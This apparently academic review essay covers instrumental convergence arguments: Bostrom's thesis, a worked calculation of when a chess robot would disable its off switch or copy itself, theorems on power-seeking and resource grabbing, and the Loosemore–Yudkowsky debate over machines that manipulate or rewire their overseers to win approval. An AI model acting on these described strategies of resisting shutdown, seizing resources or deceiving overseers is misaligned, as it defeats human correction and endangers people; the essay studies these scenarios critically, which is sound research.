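
*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard form. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those instrumental goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though people with very different aims all file them to save themselves trouble.

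Bostrom lists five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He also gives many exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need to protect any particular machine, as long as something with its goals survives. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be more intelligent. His example of an animal that stops needing its intelligence is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. An agent may also gain nothing by trying to expand if competitors already hold everything within reach.

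Many of these exceptions matter less for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Bostrom describes one that can build self-copying space probes. By launching a single successful probe, it could eventually reach much of the universe, so gaining more resources would take very little effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant matter to build defences and to calculate better ways of running the planet. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop it from expanding. The benefits of a probe sent in a hundred million years count for almost nothing today, but the resources needed to send it are discounted just as heavily, because they would also be used in the distant future.

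The web page *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and describes a superintelligent AI that hides its activities until its infrastructure is safe from attack, and that stops other projects from creating competitors. These plans are plausible for an agent in that position, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't predict anything so specific. He says we can predict that a superintelligence will pursue the instrumental goals, but that it may do so in ways that don't occur to people.

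### What the chess robot would calculate

A reason to resist the switch may be too weak to affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot has 1,000 games left and would win them all, but there is a 20% chance that its owner will unplug it before the first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 wins. Disabling the switch takes as long as five games but removes the risk, so it can then expect 995 wins, and a robot that cares only about wins will disable it.

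With only ten games ahead, disabling the switch lowers the expected total from 8 to 5. It gains 20% of the remaining games but loses five, so it raises the total only if more than 25 games remain. The robot's goal and intelligence are the same in both cases.

Designers can also add a penalty to the goal for touching the switch. If the penalty equals 300 wins, disabling the switch with 1,000 games left to play is worth 695 wins, which is less than leaving it alone, so the robot doesn't touch it.

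| Games ahead | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Disable it, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | −295 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | −280 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 995 | 695 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,995 | 9,695 |

The last row shows the weakness of a fixed penalty. The gain from disabling the switch grows with the number of games, and above 1,525 games it exceeds the five lost games and the penalty combined. A penalty that works in a short test may therefore fail in a robot that runs for years.

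A robot that cares less about later games can have a short horizon even if it could play forever. If each game counts for 95% as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 20 wins. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 16 and disabling it about 15.5, so the robot leaves it alone. At 99%, the series is worth 100 wins, and the robot disables the switch because doing so is worth about 95 and leaving it alone about 80. Discounting matters here, unlike in Bostrom's example of the probes, because disabling the switch means giving up wins now for more wins later.

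Omohundro's drives apply only if nothing explicitly counteracts them. The penalty counteracts them only for the act it covers. If the robot could copy itself to another machine by giving up 20 games, and its goal counted the copy's wins, it would expect 980 wins without touching the switch. A time limit has the same problem. Omohundro warns that a system with a carelessly designed limit may build helpers that have none, which would be worthwhile if its goal counts what they achieve after it stops.

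Designers could instead credit the robot with extra wins if its owner unplugs it. If the robot has 1,000 games left to play, it will still disable the switch when the credit is below 975 wins. A credit above 1,000 makes being unplugged better for the robot than playing, which gives it a reason to provoke its owner. A goal can therefore make a machine accept shutdown, but even in this simple case the credit has to fall within a narrow range. This example doesn't settle how far the words "without special precautions" limit Omohundro's claim.

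The calculation also assumes that disabling the switch will certainly work. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because a lower chance of success makes cooperation more attractive. If the robot never plays again after a failed attempt, it should try to disable the switch only if its chance of success is above about 80%, since 0.804 × 995 is about 800. But if success also gave it enough stolen computers for 10,000 wins, a chance of just over 8% would be enough. Uncertainty therefore makes a machine cautious only if cooperation already gives it a good share of what it could seize.

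### Must a capable machine maximise a utility function?

The robot in these calculations maximises expected utility. Omohundro claims that almost every sufficiently powerful system will come to behave this way. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) disputes the starting point, denying that existing optimisation algorithms have goals in the human sense. That is a reasonable objection to the word "goals", but a system that predicts results and chooses between them can behave the same way, whatever we call its states.

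The usual argument for the further step is that anything else leaves an agent open to exploitation. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She has a ticket to New York and will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers. She pays to exchange it for Memphis, pays again for Chicago, and pays a third time for New York. This series of trades, which economists call a money pump, leaves her with her original ticket and three dollars less.

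Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses that somebody might exploit later, and repair them if this didn't take too many resources. He then relies on the expected utility theorem, which he takes to say that an agent must either behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation. Bales examines the resulting argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*: an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss, and advanced AI should avoid such losses, so it should behave as if it maximised expected utility.

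Bostrom himself doubts that the threat is strong enough. He considers agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker can arrange bets that such agents are sure to lose, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet one, or has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves the effort of correcting them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a deeper objection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). "Coherence theorems" usually refers to results that supposedly show that any agent without a utility function will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. His main target is completeness, the requirement that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A utility function needs completeness because it assigns each option a number, and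 any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

Suppose a robot values both chess and checkers but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers one package of games to another only if the package has more of one game and no less of the other, so it has no preference between 10 games of chess and 10 of checkers. It also has no preference between 11 games of chess and 10 of checkers, whereas a robot that was exactly indifferent between the original packages would prefer the 11 games of chess. A trader might try to exploit this by offering to swap the robot's 11 games of chess for 10 of checkers, and then those for 10 of chess. The robot has no objection to either swap taken alone, but making both would leave it with one less game of chess.

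The robot can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down. If it never accepts an option it considers worse than one it gave up earlier, it refuses the second swap and keeps the checkers. It still has no exchange rate between the games. Thornley argues that this kind of policy protects an agent with incomplete preferences, so the threat of exploitation doesn't force it to adopt a utility function.

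John Wentworth and David Lorell responded in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent would still have a reason to fill the gaps. They treat it as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Here, one member cares about chess and the other about checkers. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers the robot gets. Heads gives it three games of checkers for one of chess, and tails gives it three of chess for one of checkers. If the members decide after the toss, one of them will veto whichever offer comes up. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains one game on average. The robot then trades as if it had an exchange rate between the two games.

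This reply shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can miss out on gains, but not that somebody can exploit it. The pressure on the agent depends on whether it expects such offers and can commit in advance. It could settle the trades it expects and still have no preference about many other things.

One of those other things could be when it shuts down. Thornley has proposed training agents to lack a preference between futures in which they shut down at different times. A chess robot trained this way could prefer winning to losing over any given period but have no preference between running for 200 games and 1,000. It would then have no reason to give up five games for the longer run. The proposal needs more than this to handle risky choices, and designers would have to find a way to train such preferences. Still, it describes a capable, goal-directed agent that doesn't fit the standard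 calculation.

The theorem also doesn't restrict what a utility function can value. A robot could assign 1 to every history in which it obeys its owner's instructions and 0 to every other. It would maximise expected utility and still step away from the plug when told to. The chess robot is dangerous because it values a long series of future results and gives no weight to how it gets them. Such an agent doesn't need complete preferences to resist unplugging, since it only has to prefer more victories to fewer. Thornley's objection therefore doesn't refute the argument about the chess robot, but it removes a supposed guarantee that every capable system will become something similar.

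### A theorem about taking what is useful

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to support Omohundro's reasoning mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions require certain resources, and some produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always follows a strategy that maximizes this sum.

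The theorems concern what the agent does in a region it is indifferent to, where people might live. Indifference means that every state of the region has the same value to the agent. The theorems use the idea of a "cheap lunch", a plan that gives back every resource it uses and produces something extra at some point. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later return that energy and go on producing more.

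If a cheap lunch exists in the region and the resources it temporarily uses aren't needed for the agent's other plans, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region. This result is fairly weak, because an equally good strategy might leave the region alone. The next theorem also assumes that the extra resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every best strategy then takes resources from the region.

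A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose the best result elsewhere is worth 800 without the region's resources and 995 with them, a gain of 195. The agent still takes the resources if the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth less than 195 to it. The reasoning is the same as in the chess calculation. The theorem does not cover a concern worth 300, just as a penalty of 300 made the robot leave the switch alone.

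An agent that cares about a region may still change it drastically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible, and ones count for more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit but releases a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip one. If the agent doesn't value a region and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If it values the region, it burns or sets to one nearly every bit there. Inhabitants who liked a particular pattern of zeros and ones would probably lose it in either case.

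The model also helps in assessing two reasons for optimism. An agent that can use energy from both the Earth and space has no reason to choose between them unless taking the Earth's energy uses more resources than it provides. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because there is far more energy in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and, on average, has another 100 million joules stored in biomass. The agent in the model trades for as long as trading brings in more than taking by force, so people who are much weaker than it can't rely on the argument that intelligent systems will cooperate because trade is useful for most goals.

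Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the proofs are easy and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The conclusion is close to the assumptions, since an agent that finds the best possible strategy won't waste a useful resource it can take without giving anything up. Finding that strategy in the real world would require near omniscience. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. Other agents are treated as parts of the environment whose reactions the agent can predict. The model doesn't show when a machine with limited knowledge would start to behave this way.

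### How many goals favour power

Another way to support the thesis is to count goals, as Alexander Turner and colleagues do in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. They define power roughly as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from a given state.

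For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal gives each of the four states an independent random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so three goals in four favour staying on. If staying on let it choose among 99 final states, 99 goals in 100 would favour it.

The theorems apply even when the values aren't random in this way. They cover the variants of any given goal that come from swapping its values between states. If the environment has the right symmetries, so that one choice contains copies of everything the other offers and more, the larger choice is optimal for most of those variants. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to some agents that don't act optimally. The extended result depends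 on how readily a change in the goal redirects the agent's behaviour.

Whether a theorem of this kind predicts anything about a real machine depends on which goals the machine is likely to have. Developers don't pick goals at random, and training might favour goals that give shutdown a high value or goals that lead to resistance. The result also depends on how the values of different states are correlated. If the 99 states with the robot switched on differ only in details that don't affect its goal, they have nearly the same value. The comparison is then between on and off, and the chance that a random goal favours staying on falls from 99% to about half.

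In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also begins with randomly chosen desires, and he finds much less convergence than Bostrom claims. He finds that a rational agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires and give it more choices later, but he finds no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list. The tendencies he does find can be slight. For example, if one option leads to a single result and another lets the agent choose later between two, an agent with random desires will prefer the second option two times out of three. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

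In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues that the theorems fall short of showing that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. There is certainly a gap between the formal results and that conclusion. A robot that stays on because this leaves it three possible futures instead of one is seeking power in the technical sense, but it may not harm anyone. To conclude that such a robot would rob a bank, defenders need to show that harmful options exist, that the robot can find and carry them out, and that they serve its goal better than the harmless ones. Experiments with real systems are relevant to part of this.

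In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but doubts that this always helps to predict what an agent will do. It is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. If a chess robot must choose between a million pounds and access to a supercomputer, each option would let it do things the other wouldn't. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled both the money and the supercomputer could do whatever either would allow, so we could say that its position was more powerful without knowing its goal.

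## The objection that such a machine would contradict itself

In the arguments for the three scenarios, a machine's intelligence and its goal are separate, so a better planner can pursue the same bad goal more effectively. Hibbard and Loosemore think this is contradictory, because a machine intelligent enough to carry out one of these plans would also be intelligent enough to see that the plan was a mistake.

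### Hibbard's two assumptions

In his 2006 reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard argued that the Smiley Tiling assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet so unintelligent that it can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He called these assumptions obviously contradictory. He added that engineers can train even a simple neural network to tell the two apart, and that face-recognition systems already identified people well in surveillance video.

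The remark about training misses part of Yudkowsky's point, since engineers can only train a network to reject objects they have thought of. The charge of contradiction is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the machine's design. A machine with the fixed recogniser of the 2001 proposal could be brilliant at planning and poor at recognising smiles without contradiction, much as a good chemist can be colour-blind. Hibbard came close to saying this on 7 June 2006, when he complained that Yudkowsky's example combined general success at intelligence with an "absurd failure of intelligence" in the part that recognises people and their emotions.

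Two days earlier, Hibbard had told Yudkowsky that he had "moved beyond" a fixed recogniser because the world keeps changing. Now he repudiated the idea outright, although he wasn't sure the old design had to fail. He thought a superintelligence might realise that people would be happier if they could take on other physical forms and still count as human, and might change its own recogniser to allow this. But if engineers were counting on that, he reasoned, they might as well build in the learning from the start.

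Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to say which kind of failure he was predicting. The story of the tanks illustrates a failure of intelligence, because the network never learned to do its job. If Yudkowsky believed that a machine could succeed at intelligence and still turn out unfriendly, Hibbard wanted him to show this for a well-designed machine, which he described as follows:

- It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as people change.
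- It gives the dead the lowest possible happiness, so killing unhappy people never helps.
- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people affect one another's happiness.

A machine like this wouldn't tile the galaxy with smiley faces, but it might still put people in the jars. People whose brains it had rewired would be happy for the rest of their lives, the machine would recognise this correctly, and the surgery wouldn't count against it under anything on the list. The improved design fixes the failure of intelligence in the Smiley Tiling but leaves the Dopamine Drip more or less intact. Anyone who thinks the drip is also a contradiction has to explain why intelligence would stop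 a machine from using a method that works.

### Two kinds of machine

Loosemore tried to supply that explanation. In 2012 he named the supposed error the Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence, and his 2014 paper extended Hibbard's charge to all three scenarios. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles. Yet Muehlhauser ascribes the same idea to a superintelligence. A reader of the 2015 version replied that some people would gladly have their own pleasure centres stimulated. Loosemore answered that he had no quarrel with volunteers, but that it was insane to claim people had asked for the treatment while forcing it on them as they screamed in protest.

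He says the scenarios all arise from assuming a particular type of machine, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It reasons with statements made of symbols and decides what to do by calculating expected utility. He contrasts it with a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which large numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they settle.

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
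|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Symbols that each stand for something definite in the world | Elements that may have no clear meaning on their own |
| Inside each element | No active machinery that could make combinations unpredictable | Active machinery, so a group can behave in ways its members don't |
| Reasoning | Rules derive new statements from old ones, each with a degree of truth | Elements change state to satisfy many weak constraints at once |
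| Goals | Written statements, which the machine breaks into subgoals, and a utility function | Spread over the same kind of network, so context has a large influence |

The description of the logical design covers only the machine's core. The machine could still use a neural network to process images from its cameras.

A weak constraint is a preference that the system can override. Suppose a reader sees a smudged word that begins with W-O-R and ends in what could be a K or an R. Only K makes an English word, so she reads it as WORK, but she could still accept WORR if it turned out to be a surname. Loosemore cites an early computer model of word recognition that consisted entirely of such constraints and, he says, worked better than any step-by-step program.

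He expects goals to work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pleasure counts for 5 points in a plan's score, and that 300 other things the machine associates with happiness, such as consent, friendship and not screaming, count for 0.1 each. The drip earns 5 points for pleasure but can lose 30 for everything else, so the system doesn't settle on it, even if no programmer thought to write a rule against drips.

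One reader reasonably doubted that this was very different from giving the machine a utility function. A system that settles into the state that best satisfies its constraints is also maximising something, and Loosemore describes his systems as searching for configurations of minimum energy. The more important difference is how much information the goal contains. Three hundred associations cover far more of what people care about than a single number for pleasure, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a safe goal must contain a great deal of information. But the constraints might still not cover enough, and a powerful search might find some strange state that satisfied them better than a good life would.

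### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

According to Loosemore, people who imagine logical machines also give them a rule that he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once a machine with this rule has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its own reasoning may be faulty, even when it sees evidence that the conclusion is wrong. It can still be uncertain, and might conclude, for example, that a plan has a 90% chance of working. But it can't treat a protest from its programmers as a reason to doubt the reasoning that produced the 90%.

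A superintelligence would know that this process was unreliable. Loosemore lists some of the facts it would know about itself:

- Many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries. If it reached a conclusion about infelicity, it might be unable to point to a definite example of one.
- New information can overturn what it now accepts as true.
- The probabilities it uses are open to many kinds of error.
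- Engineers may be revising its reasoning methods, and a revision can change its conclusions in unexpected ways.
- It has limited resources, so it has to cut searches short, and a conclusion can depend on where it stops.

The contradiction is that the machine knows it is fallible, but its design makes it behave as if it were not. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error can set it against their intentions, and that the dopamine drip is a perfect example of such an error. He says the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. He finds it incredible that any intelligent system, let alone an unstoppable one, could tolerate this contradiction.

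Loosemore insists that the objection assumes nothing about human values, so defenders of the doomsday arguments can't dismiss it as the mistake of expecting machines to think like people. He also complains that two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, have replaced the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with a technical one that lets defenders apply the word to a relentless optimiser. One of his readers suggested distinguishing clever systems, which are good at finding plans that achieve some result, from wise ones, which are good at judging what would follow from a plan and whether it is desirable. In these terms, Loosemore believes that no machine could become clever enough to be dangerous without also becoming wise, because he regards considering context as the "bread and butter" of a superintelligence.

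His evidence that anybody holds the Doctrine is weaker than he suggests. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the Golem Genie as literal, and he reads this as a clear statement of the Doctrine. But a machine that takes its instructions literally can still doubt its arithmetic, its measurements and its predictions. He also reports that when he presented the paper at a meeting, Omohundro accepted without hesitation that the Doctrine was implicit in the machines Omohundro and others were describing. How much this supports his claim depends on what Omohundro understood the Doctrine to be.

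That matters because the definition shifted. In the essay, the Doctrine is an inability to doubt. When readers questioned Loosemore in 2015, he defined it by what the machine does. In that version, the machine decides to force the drip on people despite overwhelming evidence that this conflicts with making them happy. They scream, beg it not to, and explain that happiness involves more than dopamine. Engineers would normally take such a conflict as a sign that the planner had failed, and would want the machine to stop for repairs. The machine knows that its planner can fail like this but goes ahead anyway, and the Doctrine is just a label for that behavior.

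A reader pointed out that doing something foolish because you think you are right differs from seeing that it is foolish and being unable to stop. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, and said that the people who proposed such machines had never made clear what the machines would be thinking. But the difference affects the charge of contradiction, because a belief and a compulsion can't contradict each other, at least not in the sense that two beliefs can. A man who is afraid of flying, for example, may know that aeroplanes are safe and still take the train. Loosemore answers that a machine that always acts as though its planner is right implicitly believes that it is. His opponents reply that the machine's goal stays fixed, not its opinion of its own reasoning.

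Another reader objected that people hold contradictory beliefs and are still intelligent enough to be dangerous. Loosemore replied with three complaints. First, he asked how a logical machine would function with a contradiction in the component that controls everything else, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Second, he asked why a superintelligence that understood its own design would leave such a damaging fault alone. Third, he asked why the fault would appear only when the goal is human happiness. He argued that if the planner produces plans that conflict with everything the machine knows about its goal, it should have done so with other goals throughout its development, and a machine that kept making such mistakes would never learn enough to outwit anyone.

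This argument from the machine's upbringing is probably his best, but it works only if the planner is faulty. In his example, a gardening machine has to pick strawberries, and its planner tells it to use a flamethrower, although it knows that the strawberries would reach the kitchen as charcoal and it can hear the people there protesting. Such a machine would be dangerous to people nearby, but it wouldn't take over the world. One of his readers pointed out that a flamethrower is a bad way to get strawberries, while the dopamine drip is a good way to get what the nanny's stated goal measures. A machine with an excellent planner and one badly defined goal could be right about physics, chemistry and chess, and might show no sign of trouble during its upbringing.

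### Asking the programmers first

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection in a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes. He wrote that even competent programmers slip into imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that looks over its own code and decides to bypass any part with undesirable results. Loosemore replies that engineers could do without the ghost by writing another part of the program, which he calls the checking code, to compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. In the later versions, he points out that developers already build checks into working systems. Yudkowsky had himself suggested something similar and called it "an extremely good idea".

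Yudkowsky worried that programmers could get the checking code wrong too. If they program the machine to maximise their satisfaction with its code, it might do this better by rewiring their brains than by making any change to the code. Loosemore finds this story absurd. In it, the machine plans to cover the universe in smiles, asks the programmers, learns that they object, and then rewires them so that they will say yes. He asks why a machine that has to ask before it acts didn't ask before rewiring them.

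In the first version, he mostly left this as a question. In the IEET version, he added that Yudkowsky must be assuming that efficiency comes before everything else, including the instruction to check. He says it would be trivial to put efficiency far down the machine's list of priorities, and that the argument for the Smiley Tiling would then fail.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to be describing different programs. Suppose there are ten programmers, and that correcting the code would satisfy eight of them while rewiring the programmers would satisfy all ten. A machine that maximises the number of satisfied programmers would choose rewiring. It has no separate instruction about efficiency that could be given a lower priority. Now suppose the machine instead needs the programmers' approval before it carries out any plan. It would have to propose rewiring to the programmers as they are now, and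 they would refuse. Loosemore is right that Yudkowsky's example doesn't defeat a rule like this, but wrong to think that the example depends on a special directive about efficiency.

The rule is only as good as its definitions of "plan", "asking" and "approval". Loosemore described the procedure more fully in 2015. The machine would check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan uses force, the machine consults a sample of people and predicts how others would react. At any hint of an objection it asks everybody on Earth, and if a single person objects, it doesn't force anyone to go along with the plan. If even the experts can't understand what it proposes, people can refuse for that reason alone.

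One reader expected somebody to veto everything out of spite. The veto applies to plans that force something on people, but nearly every large project does that, including a new motorway. A more serious problem is that the machine chooses how to explain its plans. If it looks for explanations that win approval, it may find manipulative ones, and the checking code works only if it classifies manipulation as force. Loosemore replied that a swarm design would do this automatically, since it would connect manipulation with deception and deception with harm. This may be true, but the safety of the checking code would then depend on the swarm design, so the reply doesn't help a logical machine.

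The reply also assumes that the machine's concept of manipulation matches ours. Loosemore believes that systems made of weak constraints tend to converge on the same concepts, and that one can translate between two such systems without nasty surprises. When a reader asked for the mathematics, he said he was still working on the proof.

### A machine that repairs itself

Loosemore's essay ends optimistically. If somebody did build a Canonical Logical AI, he expects it to notice the contradiction and remove it. In the 2014 version, the machine redesigns itself to take in as much context as possible, which turns it into a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, and it puts the checking code in the most secure place it can. In the later versions, the developers have the machine help redesign itself, long before it has access to any dopamine. It recommends the change because it predicts that it will otherwise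 become more unstable, not out of regard for human values. As a side effect, the checking code has final authority over every plan.

The essay's opening summary became more cautious. In 2014 Loosemore predicted that the machine would "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". A year later, he wrote that it would make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer". This is a large retreat, since a more stable machine isn't necessarily safer, and a safer one may still be dangerous. But both versions end by claiming that even the worst-designed logical machine "will never become" any of the three monsters.

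The prediction that the machine would repair itself is also hard to reconcile with others in the same essay. In the 2014 version, the machine would "blow a logical fuse" on its first day. In the later versions, the contradiction would paralyse it before it became intelligent enough to be a threat, and the logical design is probably too inflexible to reach human-level intelligence at all. Neither a paralysed machine nor one too limited to understand its own design can help to redesign itself. Any of these outcomes would prevent the scenarios, so Loosemore needs only one of them to be right, but they can't all support his claim about self-repair.

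The machine also needs a motive to repair the fault, presumably that an unstable reasoner is worse at achieving its goals. That is very close to Omohundro's argument that goal-driven machines will improve themselves, which Loosemore dismisses as "moot". Omohundro also expects a machine to protect its goal while it improves everything else, and a machine that had learned to doubt its reasoning could do the same. It might check its calculations more carefully, gather more evidence and find a more reliable way of rewiring people. The repair would make the machine safe only if it counted a conflict with its programmers' intentions as its own error. Loosemore describes the conflict that way throughout, but he doesn't show that the machine would.

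### Seven billion examples

Loosemore cites humans as evidence that his alternative, swarm relaxation intelligence, works. He counts the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote as examples of it. By contrast, he argues, nobody has built a logical machine with anything like general human ability, so claims about what such machines would inevitably do have no examples to support them.

The lack of examples is a fair criticism of anyone who calls the scenarios inevitable. But counting people as swarm relaxation intelligences depends on a theory of how human thinking works, which he takes from 1986 work by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton on networks of simple units. Even if the theory is right, nobody designed those seven billion minds, so they don't show that engineers could build one. In the IEET version, but not in the 2014 paper, he concedes that there is little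 or no research into using the idea for a whole system and that no one has built a swarm relaxation AGI, which means neither side has a machine as an example.

People are also mixed evidence for safety. Some kill out of anger, for money or for a cause, although their minds take in plenty of context. People who don't kill usually have social instincts and need other people's cooperation, and the description of the swarm design mentions neither. People are also roughly equal in strength, so we can't learn much from them about what one person would do with power over all the rest, and the record of absolute rulers isn't encouraging.

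One reader listed conclusions that a system of weak constraints might reach, such as sterilising people with genetic abnormalities or rewriting the minds of people with minority moral views. Loosemore asked what had happened to the constraints against such things, since thousands of them would have to fail independently and at the same time. The reader answered that the system had counted those constraints, so they hadn't failed, but others had outweighed them. The reader added that intelligent people had reached every one of these conclusions.

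Much of Loosemore's case depends on the word "independently". Suppose a hundred constraints bear on a plan, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the system misbehaves only if more than half are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of misbehavior is less than 1 in 10^23. But if there is a 1% chance that a single flaw in what the machine has learned will corrupt all hundred, the risk is at least 1%, and adding more constraints of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Another reader doubted that the errors would be independent, and Loosemore replied that in systems of this type they are. Human prejudice suggests otherwise, since someone who grows up despising a group of people tends to be wrong about their honesty, abilities and feelings all at once.

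Readers couldn't settle this by studying Loosemore's design, because he hadn't published it in full. In 2015 he said that some details had appeared in his papers but that the design was "largely under wraps", because the mechanisms that made it safer also made it extremely powerful. He referred people to the 1986 work, to a paper by Douglas Hofstadter, and to a chapter on brain imaging, written with Trevor Harley, that includes a sketch of the system. He didn't think anyone could give a mathematical guarantee that such a system would behave correctly, but he hoped for a statistical argument like the ones physicists use to predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Physicists can check their prediction against a real gas, but Loosemore's readers didn't have the finished argument or a machine to test.

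## The reply that the machine would understand and not care

Loosemore's critics concede more than he sometimes acknowledges. They agree that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant by "happy" and would understand the people begging it to stop, but they deny that this knowledge would change what it does. The machine picks the plan that scores best by its goal, so its makers' wishes affect the choice only if the goal gives them some weight. Similarly, a strong chess player often knows which move her opponent is hoping for and plays a different one.

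### No ghost in the machine

People often tell Yudkowsky that a machine able to edit its own code will simply delete any constraints its programmers gave it. In his June 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine*, he asks where the decision to delete them would come from. The same question applies to Loosemore's more optimistic expectation that the machine would reject a bad goal.

An AI is its program, and whatever it decides results from its code and the data the code takes in. Yudkowsky thinks people mistakenly imagine programming as giving orders to a small person inside the computer, who reads them and decides whether to obey. A machine can still do things its programmers didn't think of. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue found better moves than its programmers could have, but every move followed from code they had written.

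One story he quotes is about a student whose program always gave zero as the price of some apples and carrots because it printed the total before calculating it. The student thought the right order was obvious and that the computer should have rearranged the lines. A reader of the essay took the student's side, pointing out that a different kind of programming language could have handled the lines in any order, but such languages can do this only because somebody designed them to. Engineers can build a machine that looks for mistakes in its instructions, but making a machine more intelligent doesn't automatically make it look for them.

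Nine days later, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky generalized the point. For any argument, however convincing people find it, he expects at least one possible mind not to accept it. There are two to the trillionth possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given trait has that many chances to be true. This is enough to answer the claim that no intelligent machine could ignore a good argument. But we can learn very little from it about the machines engineers will build, because engineers don't pick minds at random.

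### Noticing a difference and judging it

Hibbard had objected that a machine able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. When a commenter on *Magical Categories* made a similar point, Yudkowsky replied that noticing the difference doesn't settle which smiles to class as positive. The smile of someone with burns over half their face also differs from ordinary smiles, and a superintelligence would notice that both cases are unusual. People want to include the burned face and exclude the tiny smiley face because of their own values.

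A deeper understanding of the world wouldn't supply those values, because there are many deep ways to sort the same things. An apple is both a product of evolution and something to sell, and neither description is the correct one. Yudkowsky added that better recognition would count against Hibbard's first proposal, in which smiles reinforce the machine's behaviour, because a machine that never confused smiles with happiness would go on pursuing smiles.

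### Bensinger's genie

Rob Bensinger turned these points against Loosemore in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a LessWrong essay from 6 September 2013. It opens with a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up standing in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to obey, and that nobody made it hate him, so the disaster must be impossible. He overlooks the possibility that it understood his wish and had no interest in granting it.

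The passage Bensinger quotes comes from Loosemore's article on the Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence. Loosemore argued that a machine that couldn't tell maximising pleasure from putting everyone on a drip would miss most other subtle facts too. It might not know that a million amps would fry its circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, and so would never have become powerful.

Bensinger replies that a superintelligence's map of the world would include its makers' true values, but that nothing follows about its utility function. He then considers the obvious remedy, which is to tell the machine to do what we mean. He compares three ways of building a friendly machine:

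- Work out how meaning works in general, program the machine to follow the real meaning of instructions, and tell it to satisfy our preferences.
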